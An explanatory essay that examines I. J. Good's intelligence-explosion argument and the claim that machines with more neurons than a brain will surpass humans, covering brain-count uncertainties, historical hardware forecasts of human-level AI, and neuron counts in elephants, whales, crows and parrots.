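# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI and the Objections from Neuron Counts and Brain Complexity

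## What the two arguments claim

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, contains the best-known argument that such a process would carry machines far past human intelligence. A simpler argument, often presented beside it, is that a machine with more artificial neurons than a human brain has nerve cells can be expected to be more intelligent than a human. People cite both when they warn that humans could lose control of AI. The standard objection to the size comparison is that ability depends much less on how many parts a brain or network has than on how those parts fit together and what it has learned.

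### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "unquestionably", Good wrote, an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. With the unstated steps written in, the argument runs:

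1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than any human does.
3. Humans designed the machine, so a better designer than any human can improve on it.
4. Each improved machine can improve on itself in the same way, and the gains do not dwindle or slow to a crawl.
5. Therefore machine intelligence rises rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

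Good left lines 3 and 4 unstated, and the argument is most likely to fail at those lines. His definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but large organisations design large machines. A system that outperforms any single engineer might not outperform the several thousand people who built it, though many copies of it might. On line 4, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

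Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his judgment of timing but not against his argument, because the argument doesn't specify when such a machine would be built.

### The argument from neuron counts

A neuron is a nerve cell that fires brief electrical pulses in response to signals from other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on the next. Its strength can change with use, which is part of what happens when someone gets better at playing the piano through practice.

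Brains produce intelligence, the argument goes, and they do it with neurons. A human brain has a certain number of them. A machine with more should therefore be more intelligent than a human. In numbered form:

1. Brains produce intelligence through the activity of their neurons.
2. More neurons make for more intelligence.
3. Engineers can build a machine whose artificial neurons do the work of biological ones, and can give it more of them than a human brain has.
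4. Therefore such a machine will be more intelligent than a human.

Some versions of the argument count computing power instead of neurons, but the structure is the same. Both versions need an estimate for the brain, and the available estimates are less certain than their fame suggests.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71, whose counts ranged from about 79 to 95 billion. The study did not list the individual counts, so Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed them from the published average, standard deviation and range. With only four data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. It gave an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion.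 The two intervals meet only at 73 billion, and neither sex, age nor brain weight clearly explains the gap. The 86 billion figure is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude, but the counts are too imprecise to support a claim that a machine matches the brain to within a fifth.

The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that only about 16 billion of those neurons, or 19 per cent, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of language and planning. It also reports that individuals can differ in cortical neuron number by 100 per cent or more.

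Synapses are even harder to count than neurons. Commonly quoted estimates range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a rough estimate of 180 to 320 trillion. Microscope studies suggest that the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex, has about 20 billion neurons with some 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses in total. The neocortex takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume but uses only 44 per cent of its energy, so the whole brain might have 1.3 to 2.3 times as many. A higher figure of 700 trillion seems to come from mistakenly applying the 7,000 average to every neuron in the brain. The number of synapses per neuron also varies enormously. AI Impacts notes that most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few synapses, while a single Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have up to 200,000.

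### The machine's side of the comparison

An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the results and outputs a number that depends on the total. Each weight is a parameter, an adjustable number. Its nearest counterpart in the brain is a synapse, so it is a mistake to compare a network's parameter count with the brain's 86 billion neurons. A "simulated neuron", by contrast, is a computer model of a real nerve cell and its electrical behaviour.

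Training sets the parameters. A program repeatedly gives the network examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. A spam filter learns this way from messages that people have marked as junk. Architecture is the arrangement of the units, meaning which ones feed which others. The same units can do things in one arrangement that they can't do in another.

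A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOPs count operations, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Better methods let engineers reach the same level with less training compute, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

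### How the arguments come apart

Either argument could hold if the other failed, because Good's premises don't involve neurons and the neuron-count argument doesn't involve machines that design machines. If neuron number turns out to be a poor guide to intelligence, engineers might still build a first-rate AI researcher through better training or a better architecture, and the loop could start from there. If every advance in AI proves harder than the one before and the loop fades out, a machine that humans had built with ten times the brain's neurons would still outthink people, provided the neuron-count premises hold, but it wouldn't set off runaway self-improvement.

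Good himself used what looks like the neuron-count argument, expressed as a budget, to supply line 1 of the argument from design. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars each, which implies ten billion neurons, about a ninth of the modern count. He thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no reason for the factor of two.

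He did see limits to counting neurons, though. He cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human and added, with an exclamation mark, that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. He allowed that a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain, whose neurons are unreliable. He also expected the machine to gain much of its ability by learning. An instructor would teach it by reward and correction, as one teaches a child. Each artificial synapse would occasionally become a step stronger when it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a step weaker after long disuse.

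Popular retellings also combine three separate claims: that machines will exceed humans, that they will do so by improving themselves, and that humans will then lose control. The first could come true without the second if human engineers kept building larger and better-trained systems. In Good's version, the machine already surpasses every human when it starts designing better machines, and the intelligence explosion comes afterwards. The version now current in AI companies starts with less capable systems, which write code and run experiments under human direction while people still do some of the work better.

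The third claim needs premises about what the machines would do and whether people could stop them, which neither argument contains. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last necessary invention, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but a few pages later he concedes that the human race might become redundant. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likewise treats loss of control as a further risk that full self-improvement "might increase". Loss of control also doesn't require self-improvement, since a system could escape human control without ever having designed a successor.

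### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Good did not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised it in the 2000s and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They find that people now use it in several inconsistent ways.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Steel tools used to make better steel tools would qualify, as would almost every other technology in human history. AI has met this definition for some time. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun observes that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Other definitions require a feedback loop that speeds up progress, with or without humans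 in it. The strictest require full automation. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that nobody has one yet.

Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on how it is defined. A month before Anthropic published that strict definition, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to AI that merely helps speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was starting to see. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has announced "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. That claim can be accurate even if AI is "not there yet", because the two descriptions refer to different things.

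The word "self" is also unclear. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise Good as predicting machines smart enough to make themselves smarter. Good mostly wrote about machines that design other machines, although he remarked that one could improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. In current practice, it is a process in which one model writes code and runs experiments, people and other models check the results, and a data centre trains a separate successor.

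Recursive self-improvement here means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration are further claims. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs such as staff and computing power stay fixed. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if good ideas ran out, and a laboratory with human staff could accelerate if the feedback were strong enough. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid, self-driven rise in AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which can happen in an equation but not in a physical machine.

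### Measuring "better"

All of these definitions require a way to tell whether one system is more capable than another. The most common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder tests, and the method estimates which tests are harder from the overlap in the tests that different models took.

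Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope, so the expected score is 25 per cent for a model with a capability of 140 and 72 per cent for one at 150. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a gentler slope, so the expected score rises only from 39 to 59 per cent over the same range.

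Epoch sets the scale by assigning scores to two models, 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. Because the zero point is arbitrary, this does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is 16 per cent more capable than GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the index can combine many benchmarks because it is not tied to anything outside the tests, but that this also makes the result harder to interpret. Epoch fits the index only to the scores of AI models and places no human on the scale, so a new record shows that models have moved relative to one another but not how they compare with people.

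## From neuron counts to superhuman machines

To compare a machine with a person, and not just with another machine, forecasters needed a scale with room for both. From the 1970s on, several of them used operations per second. They worked out a rate for the brain, looked at how fast computing was getting cheaper, and read off the year in which an affordable machine would match it. Written out, the inference has four steps:

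1. A brain performs roughly so many operations per second.
2. Computing gets cheaper at a steady pace, so a machine of that speed will be affordable by a certain year.
3. The software that makes such a machine think like a person will be ready at about the same time.
4. Therefore machines will reach human level around that year and, as computing keeps getting cheaper, will soon go well past it.

### Multiplying neurons by synapses

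The simplest way to take the first step is to multiply. With 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses each, a brain has about 6 × 10^14 synapses, or 600 trillion. The number of signals they carry depends on the assumed firing rate. If an average neuron fires once a second, the synapses carry 6 × 10^14 signals a second, and at 100 times a second they carry a hundred times as many, or 6 × 10^16.

The doubts about cell counts are small by comparison. The 7,000 figure is too high for the whole brain, and using AI Impacts' lower total would cut the answer to between a third and a half of its value. Replacing the count of 86 billion neurons with the other whole-brain average, 67 billion, would lower the answer by less than a quarter. The argument is named after the neuron count, but that is the most accurately known number in the calculation and contributes least to the spread of answers.

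To convert signals into operations, forecasters also had to decide how much calculation each signal represents, and they chose different figures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used five bits per signal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, allowed a thousand calculations for a detailed simulation of each neuron. Hugo de Garis's paper *The Artilect War*, from about 2008, assigned ten bits a second to every synapse.

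| | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Work per synapse each second | Stated result, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^11 | 5,000 | 100 signals of 5 bits | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, neuron by neuron | 10^11 | 1,000 | about 200 signals of 1,000 calculations | 10^19 |
| de Garis | 10^11 | 10,000 | 10 bits | 10^16 |

All three used the same number of neurons, but their results differ by a factor of a thousand. The results are also in different units. Bostrom multiplied by bits, which measure information, and called the product operations, which are steps of calculation. No general rule converts between bits and operations.

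### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, rather than from synapses. He chose the retina because computers could already do its job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain, a thousandth of Bostrom's upper figure.

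That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was thinking of efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without modelling the individual neurons.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the riskiest step, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computation as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that for his 1988 book *Mind Children* he had scaled up by neuron count instead and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That may well be a good reason, but the switch raised the estimate tenfold without any new finding about what the rest of the brain computes.

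Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second when it played chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. The 1988 figure implies an efficiency of about a third, which is no less plausible, so the match does little to show which figure is right.

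Kurzweil added estimates from two more brain regions. A program that locates sounds as well as people do needed about 10^11 calculations a second, and the regions responsible hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum pointed to 10^15. Kurzweil took the agreement as corroboration and used 10^16 to be safe. The agreement offers some support, but all of these circuits handle the senses or movement, which engineers already partly understood, rather than planning or reasoning. Bostrom suspected that such estimates might instead be too high, because evolution has presumably had more success in optimising low-level tasks such as edge detection, so the rest of the brain might be less efficient than the retina and easier to match.

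### From a speed to a year

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions per second and expected home computers costing about $1,000 to match it before 2030. He thought machines would overtake people one skill at a time, as a flood covers low ground before the peaks. By 1998 they had already overtaken people at arithmetic and were doing so at chess. He expected hand-eye coordination and social interaction to follow within another half century. He therefore expected the hardware about 20 years before machines that could do everything people do.

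Bostrom calculated when the best supercomputers would reach the brain's estimated processing speed. He expected 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or every 18 months. He argued that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. One of his reasons was that AIs would help to build better AIs, so his brain estimate also gives a starting date for Good's loop.

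Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain by about 2020, with the software following about a decade later. He set 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his term for a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. By then, he calculated, each year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) questions why the disruption should wait until 2045, since on Kurzweil's own figures each year's new computers would already match all human brains combined in the early 2030s.

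De Garis, who was directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, took the extrapolation furthest. If engineers could store one bit on a single atom, as he expected by about 2020, a hand-held device could process 10^40 bits a second, a trillion trillion times his figure for the brain. He called such machines "artilects" and predicted that a war over whether to build them would kill billions of people late this century. De Garis treated the ratio of bit rates as a ratio of "mental capacities", even though he also wrote that the top supercomputers of his day were close to the brain's rate and "far from being intelligent by human standards".

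These writers did consider software. Bostrom allowed 15 years for neuroscience to work out the brain's basic principles, and called that a wild guess. Kurzweil wrote that computing capacity was necessary but not sufficient, and expected increasingly sharp brain scans to supply the rest. De Garis also looked to neuroscience, aided by better tools from nanotechnology. Their third step therefore depended on scientists discovering how the brain works, and engineers copying it, about as fast as chips improved.

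### The speed argument

Another argument from hardware to superhuman machines relies on speed and needs no count of neurons. Kurzweil wrote that electronic circuits were already more than a million times faster than a neuron's electrochemical processes. A computer with a mind equal to a human's would therefore think faster. At a million times the speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about half a minute. Bostrom used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with ordinary human abilities and much greater speed. He pointed out that if hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, such a mind would keep getting faster without any improvement in its software.

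The argument assumes that somebody has already built a machine mind equal to a human one, which is the hard part. It also assumes that a mind runs as fast as its parts, but one transistor doesn't do the work of one neuron. A program needs many operations for each event in the brain, and a single processor has to do the work of many neurons in turn. Suppose a mind needs 10^17 operations for each second of thought. A machine that performs 10^17 operations a second will think at human speed, however fast its switches are. To think a million times faster, it would have to perform 10^23 operations a second, and the work would have to divide up so that processors didn't spend their time waiting for one another.

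How much the extra speed helps depends on the job. A mathematician who thought a thousand times faster could publish a great deal more, but a biologist with the same speedup would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### The cost of producing a mind

All these figures are for running a mind, but producing one also takes computation. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so on Moravec's figure a 32-year-old's brain has performed 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly the same number.

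In the same year Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report asking how much compute it would take to train, rather than run, "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew, she took several biological quantities as reference points, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. One of the lowest was the computation in a single human lifetime, and the highest was the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history.

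Most of the weight went to anchors in between, which asked what it would cost to train a network of about the brain's size with the methods of 2020. For the brain's rate, Cotra used work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The cost is roughly

training compute = operations per second × seconds per trial × number of trials

Cotra estimated the number of trials from scaling laws, the observed patterns in how networks improve with size and data. The middle term depends on how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If that takes an hour instead of a second, each trial requires 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra ran the calculation for lengths from seconds to years, then estimated when a developer could afford each total amount of computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031,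 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, rejected the method itself, not only Cotra's numbers. He argued that the brain's operations are specific to the design evolution produced, and that engineers will build human-level AI with a different, still undiscovered algorithm, which could need far more or far less computation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers draw 20 watts. Weighting several anchors does not help if none of them has a known connection to what is being forecast.

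A defender can reply that the brain at least sets an upper limit on the computation needed for human intelligence, because the brain achieves it with a finite amount. But that amount is enough only with the right algorithm. The brain proves that such an algorithm exists, but this isn't a reason to expect engineers to have it by the time they can afford the hardware.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Carl Shulman defended hardware on different grounds. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few, so computing was more likely to be the main driver of progress. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano added evidence from chess. Matching the winner of the 1995 computer championship would have taken about 50 times less spending on computing with a modern program,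 and far more than a thousand times less with modern hardware. By that test, hardware mattered far more. But software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs "basically just can't" be scaled up that far.

That result supports both Shulman's view that faster hardware drives progress and Yudkowsky's view that the amount of computing a task needs depends on the algorithm. For some algorithms, no feasible amount is enough. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, which answered from hand-written rules in the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. The computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold in the seven years since 2019, while the brain hasn't changed, which also suggests that the requirement depends on the algorithm.

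### How the forecasts fared

Several of the hardware forecasts were accurate. In *Mind Children*, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. Bostrom noted in October 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, within the period he had predicted for the lower figure. Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations a second in 2020 was less accurate. A home computer that fast could have trained GPT-3 in about four months.

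Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. By 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

AI became capable through backpropagation, a method Bostrom had doubted, which calculates which way to adjust each of a network's parameters during training. In 1998 he wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that it needed detailed corrections that the real world rarely supplies. Developers of language models got around the shortage of corrections by having networks predict the next word of existing text, which already contains the correct answer. They dealt with the poor scaling largely by buying more computers. They did not need the account of the brain that Bostrom, Kurzweil and de Garis were waiting for from neuroscience.

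Cotra's report assumed this kind of training from the start, and its date still looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, traces most of the error to one input. Cotra had expected effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the first rate and 140,000-fold at the second. She had based her estimate of efficiency gains mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and said she had done very little research on the subject. With Epoch AI's numbers, a later version of the model gives 2030. That date agrees with many current forecasts, but this is weaker support for the model than agreement with an actual event would be.

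Removing every anchor except a brain-sized network that works over hours to days barely changes the model's dates. Similarly, Kurzweil calculated in 2005 that a thousandfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. When computing grows exponentially, the date depends much more on the rate of growth, and on whether a suitable algorithm is found, than on how many operations a brain performs. In Astral Codex Ten's judgment, the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought might overtake Cotra's calculation hasn't appeared, but his expectation of an earlier date has held up better than hers.

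The hardware forecasters were right about some things that many of their colleagues got wrong. Moravec predicted that learning would matter more as computers grew, and that large machines "at the factory" would do the training and copy the results into many smaller ones. AI companies now work much like this. He was also right that early AI research had far too little computing power. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, argued in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The machines McCarthy had in mind ran at about a million instructions a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken about three billion years, or four and a half million with a 700-fold gain in efficiency.

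## Neuron numbers and intelligence in animals

The hardware forecasts compared machines with one kind of brain. Line 2 of the neuron-count argument claims that more neurons make for more intelligence, and testing that claim requires comparing several species. Good's joke about ultraintelligent whales was such a test, but he had only a rough estimate of how many neurons a whale has. Since 2005, neuroscientists have had a faster way to count neurons, which they have used on more than 200 vertebrate species. The results contradict the claim as stated. A narrower claim, that more neurons in the cerebral cortex make for more intelligence, may hold, but that depends largely on how many cortical neurons whales have.

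### Two ways to count

The older method, stereology, estimates the total from thin slices. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used it on ten long-finned pilot whales, members of the dolphin family, from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They cut one half of each brain into slabs a centimetre thick, laid a grid of points over the slabs, and worked out the volume of the neocortex from the number of points that fell on it. Then they took small bars of cortex at regular intervals, cut a section 0.04 millimetres thick from each, and counted the neurons inside small frames under a microscope. This gave a density, and

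total neurons = neurons per cubic centimetre × cubic centimetres of neocortex

Multiplying 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre by 1,209 cubic centimetres gives a total of about 37 billion. The team counted an average of 198 neurons per brain, so each counted neuron represented almost 190 million.

In the newer method, the isotropic fractionator, a researcher grinds a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. The researcher then shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread and counts them in a few small samples. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. A stain that marks only the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons, which gives the number of neurons.

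Differences in density across the cortex no longer affect the neuron count, but the count now depends on the stain used to identify neurons. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) note in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* that a few types of neuron do not take up the stain, but they think these neurons are too few to affect totals for large regions.

Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex*, dissolved visual cortex from the right half of a chimpanzee's brain, sliced the same area on the left, and got matching counts. But for the human cortex, the fractionator gives about 16 billion neurons and microscope studies give about 20 billion, and the gap is far larger for whales.

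### The elephant

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports neuron counts from the dissolved brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and contained 257.04 billion neurons, both about three times the human figures. But 250.71 billion of those neurons, or 97.5 per cent, were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.59 billion neurons, about a third of the human 16.3 billion.

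Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. If the total determined intelligence, elephants would be far more intelligent than people. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. The elephant the team studied had 45, and they suggest that the extra neurons control the trunk or process the very low-pitched calls that elephants use to communicate.

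That may be right, but the team adjusted its hypothesis to fit the result. It had previously proposed that the best guide to cognitive ability was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. On that measure the elephant has 256 billion and a human about 85 billion. Leaving out the cerebellum ranks humans above elephants, but since the hypothesis was changed to fit the elephant, the elephant isn't independent evidence for the cortex-only version.

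### The dispute over whales

Five months after the elephant count, Mortensen and colleagues reported that pilot whales have an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the fractionator's figure for humans and almost twice the figure from stereology. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) reported that killer whales, the largest dolphins, have even more. Their total was 43.1 billion, according to *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism.

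Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, reached a very different result with the fractionator. They dissolved the right half of one minke whale's brain, doubled the count, and got 3.2 billion cortical neurons. An earlier team had used stereology on the same species and got 12.8 billion. The new figure fits a rule for whales and their hoofed relatives, such as giraffes:

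cortical neurons = e^17.052 × (brain mass in grams)^0.6

Under this rule, doubling the mass of a brain adds only about 50 per cent more cortical neurons. In primates the exponent is 0.933, so doubling the mass almost doubles the number of neurons. A human brain could therefore have several times as many cortical neurons as a whale brain four times its weight.

| | Brain mass | Cortical neurons from slices (billions) | From dissolved tissue (billions) | Expected from the group's rule (billions) |
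|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | about 20 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | – | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 12.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2.8 kg | – | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37.2 | – | about 3 |
| Killer whale | 6.2 kg | 43.1 | – | 4.7 |

The two minke whale teams roughly agree on the number of non-neuronal cells in the cortex, but not on the number of neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found about 137 billion nuclei, of which 2.3 per cent took up the neuron stain. If 9.4 per cent had taken it up, they would have reported 12.8 billion neurons, as the other team did.

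Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the earlier figure of 12.8 billion on undersampling. The earlier team had examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 possible sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per frame. A sample that small mainly makes the estimate noisy. With randomly placed frames, a count of 200 neurons is typically off by about 7 per cent in either direction. Uneven density adds to the error, but it wouldn't quadruple the average. Frames that landed mostly in the densest regions wouldn't explain the gap either. Avelino-de-Souza's team divided their half of the cortex into 148 blocks, and even the densest had 4,510 neurons per milligram, less than half the average that a total of 12.8 billion would require. Either the frames favoured the densest cortical layers, or one of the methods misidentifies neurons in whales.

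Ridgway and colleagues' killer whale estimate has a more obvious flaw. They multiplied the volume of the cortex by the average neuron density at four sites, using counts they had made in the 1980s. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that this average gives each layer of the cortex equal weight, although the outermost layer is thick and contains few neurons. In the killer whale, that layer has 494 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with 37,165 in the layer beneath. Weighting the layers by thickness would lower the estimate, but the outermost layer would have to make up about nine-tenths of the cortex's thickness to reduce it from 43.1 billion neurons to 4.7 billion.

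In a 2018 dissertation, Avelino-de-Souza used the fractionator to estimate that a short-finned pilot whale had 11.8 billion cortical neurons, about four times what the rule predicts. Herculano-Houzel told the blog's author that the brain had been in preservative for a very long time, so the team could not be certain what fraction of the nuclei belonged to neurons. She said the team now had a better specimen, from a beluga whale.

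The lower figures seem more likely, because the minke team counted a whole half-brain and the result matches those for related animals. But one minke whale isn't enough evidence to settle the matter for dolphins. The team kept the left half of the brain for microscope work, so someone could repeat the chimpanzee comparison on a whale. If the higher figures are right, pilot whales have more cortical neurons than people, and the cortex-only version fails as the whole-brain version did.

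Researchers on both sides acknowledge that even if they agreed on a count, neurons in different species may not be comparable. Ridgway and colleagues say they can't be certain about this. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that cortical neurons in minke whales have shorter and less branched input fibres than those of giraffes, and may use much of their energy to produce heat.

### Crows and parrots

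Birds provide better evidence linking neuron counts to intelligence. *Bird brains*, a commentary on Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues' neuron counts, reports that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. The neurons are small and densely packed, and a larger share of them are in the forebrain. Herculano-Houzel, in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, notes that crows and large parrots have as many neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, as macaques have in the cortex, even though macaque brains are much larger. A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons.

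Their abilities are similar too, at least on some tests. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (2017) compared how many items crows and monkeys could hold in mind for a short time. Crows did better when the number was within their capacity, but their performance fell more sharply beyond it. This is only one kind of task, but a prediction based on brain weight would have put the crows far behind.

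In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues used birds to argue the opposite. They cited unpublished data that birds have far fewer neurons than mammals, and noted that some birds still use tools or recognise themselves in mirrors. The later counts greatly weaken that argument for crows and parrots.

The bird pallium doesn't have the layers of a mammal's cortex. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2020) concludes from such evidence that complex cognition requires neither a primate nor a mammalian brain plan. This counts against the view that only a copy of the human cortex could be intelligent. It doesn't show that any arrangement would work, since natural selection has shaped bird brains for as long as it has shaped ours.

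### What else might explain the differences

Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of cortical neurons best predicts differences in cognitive performance between species, whatever the size of the brain or body. Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, agree that the number matters, but find that it best fits differences in intelligence among mammals when combined with how densely the neurons are packed, how far apart they are, and how fast signals travel along the fibres between them.

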